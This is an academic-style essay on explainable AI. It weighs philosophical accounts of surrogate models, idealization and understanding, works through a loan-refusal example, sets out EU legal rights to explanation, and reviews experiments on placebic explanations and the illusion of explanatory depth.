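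Páez takes much of this from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who insist that the counterfactual inferences people draw must be true. He doubts that we can require this, because many counterfactuals can't be checked. We can't rerun the 1930s with a different central bank, for example, but anyone with access to an AI model can change its inputs and run it again. So Páez could have kept the truth requirement but applied it to the conclusions people draw from an explanation instead of to the explanation itself. A surrogate may then be false in places, as long as its users aren't wrong about the cases that matter to them.

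### Surrogates as idealizations

Fleisher also defines interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding. He calls a model interpretable, or transparent, to someone if she can understand it well enough, and explainable to her if it comes with an explanation that puts her in a position to understand why it made a decision. On his account, she understands the decision if she accepts an explanation of it and can use the causal information that explanation contains.

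Fleisher uses this account to answer the rationalization objection. He grants that a surrogate works differently from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs, but replies that the ideal gas law has both defects and still helps people understand gases. He then gives three signs that distinguish an idealization from a mistake. Idealizations make a model simpler. They can also flag what doesn't matter by giving it an obviously false value, as when physicists set the attraction between molecules to zero. And they can help us concentrate on one pattern by setting others aside, as biologists do with the bats. Fleisher finds all three in LIME, which fits a simple sum, gives unimportant features no weight and concentrates on small changes, the ones people are most likely to make.

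To try this on our applicant, suppose we fit a surrogate to applications like hers, with incomes from 35 to 45 and debt ratios from 0.4 to 0.5. Everyone in this range fails the debt test, so the bank approves those who have a guarantor and refuses the rest. The surrogate will be the rule "approve everyone with a guarantor and nobody else", with zero weight for income and debt. The rule is simple, its zero weights show that income and debt make no difference in this range, and it is never wrong there. It fails only outside the range, for people who pass both tests without a guarantor.

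So the guarantor rule is like the ideal gas law, which is also accurate within a certain range. Fleisher's reply therefore succeeds, and an explanation can teach us a good deal despite having both defects.

### Whether the reader knows where it fails

A physics student knows that molecules attract one another, so she reads the zero as "too little to matter here". Fleisher's account of flagging depends on such knowledge, since he says a competent user will recognise the value as false. Our applicant has no such background, so if she sees a chart with zeros for income and debt, she will probably conclude that the bank doesn't care about either.

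Páez quotes a warning by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter that a local approximation is "at worst misleading" if its recipient doesn't understand its limitations. In one way these limitations should be easier to find for an AI model than for a gas or a bat, because the bank can run its model on as many invented applicants as it likes, while biologists can't rerun evolution. The results may be hard to summarise, though. "Don't use this at high pressure" covers most of the ideal gas law's failures, but a surrogate for a large network may fail on scattered inputs with no pattern that anyone can name. The engineers can then report how often the surrogate agrees with the network, but our applicant still won't know whether the surrogate is right about the change she plans to make.

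*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to use surrogates that have to match the original model exactly on every input in a stated domain. A reader who knows the domain knows where she can rely on them, though how hard they are to build depends on the kinds of model involved. The second is to use hybrid systems, in which readable rules decide some cases and an opaque model handles the others. People whose cases fall under the rules can learn the actual basis of the decision, and the designers can report what fraction of cases the rules decide.

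Fleisher considers a similar worry, that we can't know whether what a surrogate tells us about the original model is true. He replies that scientists are in much the same position, because they can often understand complex phenomena only through models, which they judge by how well the models predict. He admits that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare at present. He claims only that nothing rules out successful uses in principle. This is fair, but it is little help to an applicant who can't tell whether the chart she has been given is one of the successful uses.

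### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

A Dutch example shows how an idealization can go wrong. In 2021 the national health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed the assumption. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks what makes this worse than the ideal gas law, since both are false. Her answer is a framework for separating successful idealizations from deceptive explanations, which asks about five things:

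- the purpose of the idealization, such as understanding a decision or getting a different one
- the practice it belongs to, meaning the kind of idealization it is and what justifies it
- the ideals behind that practice, such as simplicity
- the rules that turn those ideals into something we can measure
- the explanation that the user finally sees

Sullivan mostly applies Strevens's minimalist idealization, which allows us to distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. The ideal gas law passes this test. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) point out in *Idealizations and Understanding* that physicists can add more and more accurate corrections to the law, but under ordinary conditions these make almost no difference. The Dutch model fails the test because how far road pollution travels affects who is responsible, which was one of the things people wanted to know.

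By this standard, the guarantor rule could be a good idealization for one applicant and a deceptive one for another with the same figures. The rule distorts nothing that matters to our applicant if she can't reduce her debts this year. But if she is about to pay off a car loan, she needs to know that a small raise would then be enough, and the rule hides this.

Sullivan concludes that the leading feature attribution and counterfactual methods often fail. She mentions a comparison in which the best attribution method only approached 85% agreement with the original model. On her own view, though, this figure isn't enough to show that the method fails, because the disagreements might all concern cases that nobody asks about. Critics who simply list the errors in XAI methods therefore still need to show that those errors affect the cases people ask about.

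Sullivan's verdict also depends on the minimalist standard. The bat model would fail that standard, because sexual reproduction affects how traits spread. Fleisher allows LIME to leave out features that make a difference, as long as this helps people see the pattern they are interested in. Sullivan leaves room for this, because she thinks XAI may involve other kinds of idealization. But under a looser standard, readers need to know where the model is false. Biologists can safely use a model with asexual bats because they all know that bats mate.

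An explanation can be deceptive in this sense even if nobody meant to deceive. Tekkesinoglu (2026) traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, cognitive biases and organisational priorities, as well as to malice, in *When Explanations Deceive*. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn that people tend to trust explanations too much when the explanations follow the field's recommended practices. This makes it risky to put a surrogate's limitations in small print under an attractive chart.

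In the later paper *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), Páez compares rule lists and small decision trees to a more extreme kind of idealization, the toy model. Toy models are very simple models that scientists use to study complex phenomena. He notes that a toy model represents something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model. Our applicant might therefore learn a lot about the bank's software from a good surrogate without learning whether people like her repay their loans. If she used it to judge her own creditworthiness, the errors of the two models could add up. A surrogate that matches the bank's model 90% of the time, when that model is right 90% of the time, could be right about borrowers as little as 80% of the time.

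### What someone who understands can do

If understanding is a kind of success, we need to know what someone has to succeed at. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose six groups of abilities. In the table, we apply them to readers of B ("Your income is below 40"), the guarantor rule, and C (the full list of what would have secured the loan). We assume that each reader believes what she has read is complete.

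| Ability | Reader of B | Reader of the guarantor rule | Reader of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing what the output means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing whether the refusal was proper | Can check one figure for mistakes | Can check whether the bank overlooked a guarantor | Can check all three conditions |
| Predicting decisions | Right about 5 of the 8 kinds of applicant | Right about 7 | Right about all 8 |
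| Intervening to get the loan | No | Yes, if she can find a guarantor | Yes |
| Explaining how the conditions combine | No | No | Yes |
| Designing such a system | No | No | Could copy the rule, but not say why it suits the bank |

The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but Speith and colleagues don't think everyone needs them. A rejected applicant may need to predict and intervene, while a developer fixing an unfair system needs to change how it works inside. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the engineers can't specify how it does its job.

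Success means having the ability reliably. Repeating an explanation by rote or guessing correctly by luck doesn't count, so Speith and colleagues recommend asking people to rephrase explanations and to predict a range of different cases. They reject people's own reports of how well they understand. They accept that somebody could have such an ability without understanding in a more demanding philosophical sense, but reply that they are offering a useful way to measure understanding, not a definition. This seems reasonable for most purposes, although a clerk who has only watched a great many loan decisions would score perfectly on prediction.

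Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, thinks that a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it successfully for her own goals and deserves credit for acquiring them. On this view, abilities alone aren't enough. Someone with sharp eyesight can see more detail in an X-ray than someone without it, but doesn't understand it any better. A radiologist does understand it better, because she has learned to find tumours and can control how she looks for them. A stricter version adds that the person must correctly recognise that she has these skills.

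The clerk could qualify if he had worked at learning to steer applications through the system. Our applicant probably wouldn't, even after reading C, because using the letter takes so little effort. Stuart allows that someone who learns a new traffic sign at a glance may have a "deviant" kind of understanding that earns no praise. Stuart is mainly interested in scientists, whose skills usually take years to develop. Requiring effort seems out of place in a loan office, since the applicant can use what she has learned just as well if it was easy to learn.

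### A true sentence and a false rule

Although B is true and the guarantor rule is false, the rule's reader does at least as well as B's reader at almost everything in the table. Páez and Fleisher can fairly cite this as support. A strict requirement of truth would admit B and exclude the rule, even though B would mislead our applicant more. B also isn't a good idealization in Sullivan's minimalist sense if we treat it as a one-line model of the bank's decisions, because it leaves out debt and the guarantor, which both make a difference to what the applicant should do.

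But the bank shouldn't send her the guarantor rule as it stands. She might believe it, pay off her car loan for other reasons and never apply again, when a slightly higher income would then have got her the loan. The bank could write instead, "With your present debts, only a guarantor would get you the loan." This is true and keeps what was useful in the rule. It leaves out what would happen if she reduced her debts, but it no longer misleads her about that, and she can see what to ask next.

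Stating the range in which a surrogate holds can therefore turn a useful falsehood into a truth that even a strict factivist could accept. The same goes for the ideal gas law, if we add that it is accurate to within half a percent for carbon dioxide at about one atmosphere and 27°C. For a large network, the bank may not be able to find a range it can describe in a sentence, and it would then have to decide which of the applicant's possible plans to check.

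## The view that explanations of AI serve ends other than understanding

Wachter and colleagues think a bank can tell an applicant which of her plans would succeed without teaching her how its model works. They wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand why a decision went against them, contest it, and get a better one.

To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an altered application, x′, that minimises

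λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the wanted output, and the program raises λ until the search succeeds. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies, so that income doesn't dominate the distance just because its numbers are large.

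Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, incomes typically vary by 10 and debt ratios by 0.1, and λ is 5. The applicant has an income of 38 and a debt ratio of 0.45, so her current application scores 5 × (0 − 1)² + 0 = 5. With an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 0.3, it would score 0 + 2/10 + 0.15/0.1 = 1.7. An income of 45 and a debt ratio of 0.2 would also get her the loan, but the program reports the first option because it is a smaller change, scoring 1.7 rather than 3.2. Adding a guarantor would also get her the loan, and somebody has to choose which of these true counterfactuals to tell her.

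A loan applicant can follow an explanation like a recipe, and her aim is to get the loan. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, generalises the point with a distinction from biology. A warbler flies south in late August because cold air has arrived (the proximate cause) and because food is scarce in winter (an ultimate cause). Boge thinks that people who use explainable AI likewise have a proximate aim, to make some aspect of a model clear to somebody, and an ultimate aim that varies with the setting. In one of Boge's examples, a hiring system ranks April last, perhaps because she is a Black woman. If an explanation reveals this to an employee who then rejects her anyway, we can hold him responsible. Boge takes the ultimate aim to be understanding only in science, where scientists want to understand things like proteins rather than the model that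 predicts their shapes.

### Reasons for a decision

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we should usually judge software that takes over an official's job as we judge officials, by the main considerations behind a decision. If a city council bans tall buildings, we ask the members who voted for the ban for their two or three main considerations, such as protecting recreational facilities, and judge the ban by those, without asking for scans of their brains.

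Zerilli relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. We take this stance when we predict a chess computer's next move by treating it as a rational player who knows the rules and wants to win. Such an explanation can greatly idealise the calculation, but Zerilli thinks it will often be enough for judging a decision if it is brief and lets us predict the system's outputs much better than chance. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. We can describe this classifier as believing that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows that huskies also stand in snow can see that this is a bad reason, without knowing the classifier's weights.

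Predicting the outputs isn't always enough, though. Zerilli says that a surrogate that cites race, like ProPublica's for COMPAS, would be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, even if COMPAS didn't use race. But a defendant who relied on it would accuse COMPAS of using race directly, and lose. He might have had a good case that criminal history was a proxy for race, but that would need different evidence.

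Zerilli accepts that some decisions need deeper explanations. One system rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because they had recovered unusually well. They probably did so because hospitals treat them more aggressively, so a doctor who took asthma as a reason to send patients home would endanger them. The explanation "asthma, therefore low risk" is brief and describes the system's behaviour perfectly, but a doctor can't judge the recommendation until she knows about the treatment.

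In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) denies that XAI methods reveal a model's reasons. On one family of theories, a person's reasons are states that cause or dispose her to act and involve some attitude about what she ought to do. Graff finds it unclear how anything in an opaque model could ground such an attitude. On another, giving someone's reasons means showing her decision in a positive light from her own perspective, which requires her to have concerns and beliefs we can recognise. Graff thinks opaque models don't meet this condition.

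Zerilli had already said that machines don't literally have beliefs. By a machine's "belief" he means whatever helps us predict software the way a belief helps us predict a person. He also accepts explanations that don't mention beliefs, if they are brief and predict well. So he could give up the word "reason" and keep most of his argument.

But the word "reason" affects what people infer, and Graff warns that talk of reasons may create false expectations. Suppose a loan officer says she refused an application because people with large debts often fail to repay. An applicant who is about to inherit a fortune can reasonably ask her to reconsider, since the reason hardly applies to him. The bank's model will refuse him again, because it has no input for inheritances. If he reads "your debt ratio is above 0.3" as the model's reason, he will wrongly expect that the inheritance could change its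 decision.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison with people on the grounds that people who give reasons tend to hold themselves to those reasons afterwards. The loan officer will feel some pressure to refuse the next applicant with large debts, so her statement helps us predict what she will do even if it wasn't quite accurate when she made it. A surrogate's output has no such effect on the model it imitates.

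### Advice about one patient

Doctors who consult a diagnostic system usually make the decision themselves. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, ask what these doctors want from the system. They imagine one advising on a 32-year-old woman with cerebral palsy who has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. It diagnoses a respiratory infection and autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells. The doctor asks, "What about acute leukaemia?" The system answers that leukaemia wouldn't explain why the patient's blood contains panagglutinin (an antibody that reacts with red cells) or why it contains no blasts (immature blood cells).

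Bodlović and colleagues hold that understanding a diagnosis involves reasoning correctly about similar cases. The doctor mostly doesn't need this. If the patient has never been a drug addict, the doctor has no use for knowing what the diagnosis would have been if she had. The doctor wants the right diagnosis for this patient and good grounds for believing it, so Bodlović and colleagues classify the exchange as closer to an argument than to an explanation.

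They also think understanding is the wrong goal because it demands too little. On some accounts, people can understand something through false claims, or while ignoring evidence they should have considered, which isn't good enough for a doctor who wants the truth about her patient.

They concede that she sometimes needs to reason about other cases. To rule out leukaemia, she has to work out what the blood would look like if the patient had it. This is a large concession, because her main question was about leukaemia. If she couldn't see why the missing blasts count against it, she would have to take the system's word.

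However, the disease is what she needs to understand. It may not matter to her whether the system's answer is a faithful account of how it reached the diagnosis, because she can look at the blood tests herself. Bodlović and colleagues are therefore right that such an explanation can succeed without giving any understanding of the model. Whether a patient has anaemia or leukaemia does not depend on the software, but the bank's model determines whether our loan applicant gets her loan, so she has nothing else to check its explanation against.

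### Certifying the outputs

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of nearly fifty researchers, propose roughly that if experts can check a system's outputs against the world, they should do that instead of trying to explain the system to its users. Qualified experts in each field would test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify systems that perform well. Engineers would still study the insides of models for technical purposes, but wouldn't present the results to the public as explanations.

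Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that may come from familiarity, from reliance, which rests on consistent performance and doesn't require knowing how a system works. Doctors, for example, relied on aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. Afroogh and colleagues also cite Hoffman's review of 34 explainable AI systems, which found that most gave shallow explanations. The few systems that adapted interactively to their users helped them most.

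Certification suits a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, because biologists can check some of its predictions against shapes they determine in the laboratory. It suits a bank's lending model less well, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay, so the bank can't easily find out which refusals were mistakes. A model can also be accurate on average while treating a particular person badly.

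A certificate also doesn't help with mistakes in the data. Suppose an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.2 earns 83, but a clerk types 38. The certified model works as it should and refuses her. Even B ("Your income is below 40") would let her discover the error at once. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also disputes that accuracy makes explanations unnecessary in high-risk settings.

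### What European lenders owe their customers

The EU Court of Justice decided a case of this kind, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the customer could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit assessor had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

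According to the Court, this right is mainly meant to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

So a European lender can't fulfill its duty by sending customers eleven million weights, even if the weights explain the output in Hempel's sense. B would probably fail too, because it omits two of the three conditions the bank applies. C ("You would have been approved with income of at least 40 and a debt ratio of at most 0.3, or with a guarantor") is close to what the Court suggested.

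The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds another right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require an account of how the model works.

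Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The GDPR covers decisions that software makes alone, so the new right should matter most when a person makes the final decision after seeing the software's output. A commentator at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to have limited effect alongside the GDPR. Consumer groups hope for more, and the European organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

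It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so going by the dates alone, the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. Under the amended *Article 113*, the postponed rules won't apply to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. A customer could argue that the list already identifies the high-risk systems. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

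### A letter nobody reads

A bank has presumably done what the law requires even if the applicant throws C away unread, whereas a teacher has been less successful if the whole class fails to follow the lesson. In *Perlocution vs Illocution*, Sovrano and Vitali (2023) use speech act theory to explain this difference. They contrast the illocutionary side of an utterance, on which Achinstein based his theory, with its perlocutionary side, its effect on the listener, such as reassurance or doubt.

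Sovrano and Vitali argue that the law treats explaining as illocutionary. It requires the explainer to provide the necessary information in clear, ordinary language, but not to write a separate version for every kind of reader. In teaching, by contrast, an explanation counts only if the listener understands it. A lecture on general relativity may explain the theory to physics students but not to a three-year-old.

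This approach is sensible for a legal system, because a bank has to know whether its letter complies before anyone opens it, and it shouldn't escape its duty because a customer is easily satisfied. The label "illocutionary" fits imperfectly, because for Achinstein an act of explaining depends on the speaker's intention, while a bank that sincerely tries to explain can still send an unlawful letter. The effect on readers also still matters somewhat, since a court deciding whether a letter is intelligible has to consider what an ordinary customer could learn from it. The best evidence might come from giving the letter to a hundred ordinary customers and asking them what they would do next.

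### What people must know to act, contest or check

Suppose the bank tells our applicant only that an income of 40 and a debt ratio of 0.3 would have got her the loan. By spring, she has an income of 43 and a debt ratio of 0.28. She applies again because she assumes that earning more and owing less can't hurt her chances. That is true of this bank's model, but she couldn't have learned it from the counterfactual, and a more complicated model might reject her. So even someone following a recipe usually relies on some functional understanding, which C provides through the words "at least" and "at most".

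The woman whose income the clerk mistyped also needs some understanding, because she must compare the reason she was given with her payslip and infer that the correct figure would have changed the result. She needn't know anything about guarantors. Experts who certify a model need to know more. To test for sex discrimination, for example, they can change the sex on a set of applications and run the model again, but they also have to think of other inputs, such as a career break, that might stand in for sex.

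On the inferential account that Nyrup and Robinson favour, all of these people understand something, because they can draw the inferences that their purposes require. Some supporters of other ends also say that explanations give understanding. Zerilli, for example, thinks brevity matters because it lets people form "a genuine understanding of why an action was taken". He and Wachter and colleagues reject the demand for objectual understanding of the whole model, so their dispute with Páez is mostly about kinds of understanding. Páez thinks people need more than the functional kind when the stakes are high.

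Who has to understand also matters. Our applicant could hand the bank's letter to a lawyer and win her appeal without following the argument herself, but only because the lawyer followed it.

Some ends can be met without her or her lawyer understanding anything. The bank could offer to monitor her accounts and approve the loan automatically as soon as she qualified. She would get her money without needing or receiving an explanation. When an end requires no understanding, it seems to require no explanation either. This supports Afroogh and colleagues, who want to replace explanations for users, more than it supports anyone who wants to keep those explanations but give them a different purpose.

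### When the aim is acceptance

If an explanation is meant to help the applicant act or contest the decision, we can still criticise the bank's empty reply A as placation, because it helps with neither. This criticism is harder to make if the explanation is meant to gain acceptance.

Boge reports that attendees at a conference were asked to imagine that they needed cancer surgery and to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% risk that the patient would die, and a robot, with a 2% risk. Nobody knew how the robot worked, and they could ask no questions. All but one chose the human. If a hundred such patients switched to the robot, we would expect 13 fewer deaths. Boge suggests that the ultimate aim of XAI here is to use the most reliable methods with patients' consent, or even to save lives, which "has nothing to do with explanation".

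Suppose the hospital made a soothing animation of the robot at work that gave patients no information about how it operates or how safe it is. If they relaxed and agreed to the operation, the animation would have both placated them and saved lives. Boge's mention of consent suggests one objection, that patients can't properly consent to an operation if they don't understand its risks. But if they already know the two death rates and watch the animation only to calm their nerves, it seems harmless.

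The animation becomes a problem if the hospital uses it to persuade people who don't know the death rates, because it would work just as well for a robot that killed 30% of its patients. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* proposes judging explanations by how much they help someone learn about whatever her decision depends on. It counts the probability that a prediction is correct as useful in this way, although XAI researchers often leave such figures out of their field. By this standard, the death rates would be very useful to a patient choosing a surgeon, while the animation would not help her at all.

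## Whether people can tell understanding from the feeling of it

*Beyond Satisfaction* cites a review which found that much of the literature on AI explanations relies on questionnaires and interviews about users' satisfaction. Asking users is an easy way to find good explanations if people can tell when they have understood something. Trout and Nguyen argue that people often can't, and if they are right, a company could collect excellent ratings for explanations that taught nobody anything. To find out whether people can tell, we have to measure both how well they think they understand and what they can do, and check whether the two correlate.

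### Empty reasons at a photocopier

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz published an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a photocopier. An experimenter asked to go first. She gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real one and 93% when given the empty one. When the favour was large, the figures were 24%, 42% and 24%. So the empty reason worked about as well as the real one when little was at stake, but no better than giving no reason when people had a motive to think about the request.

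The experiment measured whether people gave way, which they might do out of politeness, and not whether they felt they had learned anything. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband et al., 2019) came closer to measuring this by testing placebic explanations in a prototype app that recommended healthy food. Users reported more trust when the app gave real explanations, but placebic ones had a similar effect. The study was small, and choosing lunch is more like Langer's small favour than her large one. An applicant who badly needs a loan might well notice that the bank's reply A ("Your application did not meet the model's criteria") is empty.

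### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things like crossbows, zippers and helicopters. The participants then explained how some of these worked, answered questions about them and read an expert's account. They rated themselves again along the way, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking.

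They suggested several causes. People who can name the parts of a device tend to think they know how it works. It's also hard to say what a complete explanation of a helicopter would include, whereas anyone can tell whether they know the capital of Peru. Both causes could easily affect people who read about AI models. An applicant who has heard that the bank looks at income, debt and guarantors can name all the parts of its model, and may not notice that she doesn't know how they combine.

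But people who lower their rating of how well they understand something after trying to explain it haven't always discovered a gap in their knowledge of that thing. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* describes experiments in which people who had explained helicopters or zippers also lowered their ratings for speedometers, which they hadn't explained. Failing at one explanation seems to make people more modest about their understanding in general. In another of these experiments, which also asked about common procedures, the illusion disappeared. Testing people as well as asking for their ratings helps show whether their first ratings were too high.

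Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, did this for SHAP. Their participants played private lenders on a loan platform. A model of 100 decision trees estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 borrowers at a time in a spreadsheet-like table, with each cell shaded by its SHAP score. They could also call up new borrowers or invent their own and see the model's predictions.

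They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant that they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant that they also knew how the features interacted. The researchers ran the experiment with 107 people online and with another 40 under the eye of a moderator. These were the average ratings:

| When people rated themselves | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
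| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the SHAP scores | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After taking a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked people to predict a borrower's risk by choosing one of five ranges, and two asked them to pick the riskiest or the safest of three borrowers. Guessing would get about 1.9 right on average. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85.

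SHAP scores made the online group feel that they understood the model better, and this feeling lasted while they got two-thirds of the questions wrong. After seeing their results, 67% of them lowered their ratings, and the average fell below where it had been before they saw any explanation. The moderated group spent much longer on the task, and nearly half of them had already lowered their ratings after trying to write an explanation. This shows that people can notice part of the problem by themselves if they put in some effort.

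The test doesn't show how much people learned from the SHAP scores, because everybody saw them before taking it. A rating of 4.75 can also be consistent with a poor result, since someone can know that credit history matters more than gender and still put a borrower in the wrong range. But most participants evidently expected to do better than they did.

A conversation with a chatbot may strengthen the illusion. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, asked 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work. One group put questions to a customised chatbot, which replied with explanations ChatGPT had written in advance. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing their source, and a third read nothing. The students predicted on a seven-point scale how well they could explain the answer, wrote an explanation, and then rated it.

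All groups tended to rate their own explanations lower than they had predicted, but the drop was largest in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points compared with the readers and 0.90 compared with those who had read nothing. According to *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the same experiment, the chatbot group's explanations were also less accurate than the readers'. Since both groups got the same texts, the cause must lie in how they got them. It could be the back and forth of a conversation, or knowing that the text came from ChatGPT, which the readers didn't know.

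### Placebic and useful explanations compared

If people can feel the difference between an explanation that teaches them something and one that doesn't, they should rate the useful one higher. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). A program recommended moves to people practising two tactics. Some participants got no explanation. Others got placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. The rest got explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which the researchers call actionable.

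Participants then solved new puzzles without help, scoring higher for using fewer moves and less time. On average, they scored 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.110 after none and 0.102 after placebic ones. Only the difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant, and the groups' ratings of the program and its explanations didn't differ significantly. However, the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people hadn't finished, had taken too long or had made too many mistakes. Those may be the very attempts in which people had learned nothing.

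*Beyond Satisfaction* reports their next experiment, a cleaner one on Social Security, the US public pension. Retired people can start claiming at any age from 62 to 70, and the longer they wait, the higher their monthly payments. The researchers gave each of 189 people, in three groups of 63, ten practice cases and then ten test cases. In each case, participants chose the best age for a person or a couple to claim, given their expected lifespans and benefits. An online calculator supplied the correct answers.

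After each practice case, everyone saw the correct ages, and two of the groups also got an explanation, either placebic or actionable. A placebic explanation might read that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The actionable explanation for the same case was that this person would live long, and so should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Nobody got explanations in the test. People who had read actionable ones during practice were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 2.87 years for those who had read none and 3.05 years for those who had read placebic ones.

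The actionable explanations were clearly better than the placebic ones. Their advantage over no explanation was less clear. If the explanations had made no difference, an error gap this large would still have turned up about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual standard of 5%. But the actionable group earned significantly more in bonuses for accurate answers than either other group, so good explanations probably helped a little.

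The two groups who got explanations were equally satisfied with the program, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is the paper's main evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to understanding. It's weaker than it sounds, because only one of the three statements used for the rating mentions the explanations. The other two are about whether people enjoyed the program and enjoyed working with it.

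Participants also rated three statements that addressed more directly whether the explanations had helped them understand. The actionable group agreed with these slightly more, but the researchers could not establish either that the groups differed or that they were the same. People who made smaller errors also tended to say that the explanations had helped them more. They may have sensed how much they had learned, but they had seen their errors after every test case, so they may only have been judging the explanations by those errors.

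The researchers had expected placebic explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation would, but neither experiment showed this. The experiments do show that a company choosing explanations by how much they satisfied people would have had no reason to pick the ones that taught people something.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

A reader may understand what an explanation says and then add something false. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed each person three explanations of one applicant's score: a chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

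For every explanation, the researchers asked interviewees which features had mattered most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what the applicant could do to get a better score. None of the explanations contained the answers to all of these questions. The interviewees mostly read the available information correctly, but they rarely noticed when an answer was missing, and made one up from what they assumed about how the explanation worked.

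Four participants thought that a negative SHAP score told them which way to change a feature. One reasoned that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low" and that the applicant should raise them. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that this doesn't follow. Seven participants assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and all nine inferred importance from the shape of the curves.

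Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because readers can't tell where an explanation stops being informative unless they know how it was made. Showing interviewees all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help. The interviewees tended to pick a favourite and take any apparent agreement with the other two as confirmation.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people, who saw either SHAP scores or curves. Everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants and could always choose "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of the questions. People who had seen only the explanation and a short note about it chose that answer for those six questions 28.7% of the time with SHAP scores and 16.4% of the time with curves. They got fewer than half of the ten questions right, although choosing "cannot tell" every time would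 have got them six.

Before the test, other participants spent six or seven minutes asking a chatbot about the explanation. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test. One version of the chatbot told participants when the explanation couldn't answer their question, and why. This raised their success on the six unanswerable questions to 49.7% for SHAP scores and 34.3% for the curves. Another version also showed them an explanation that could answer their question, which raised success to 65.7% and 60.6%.

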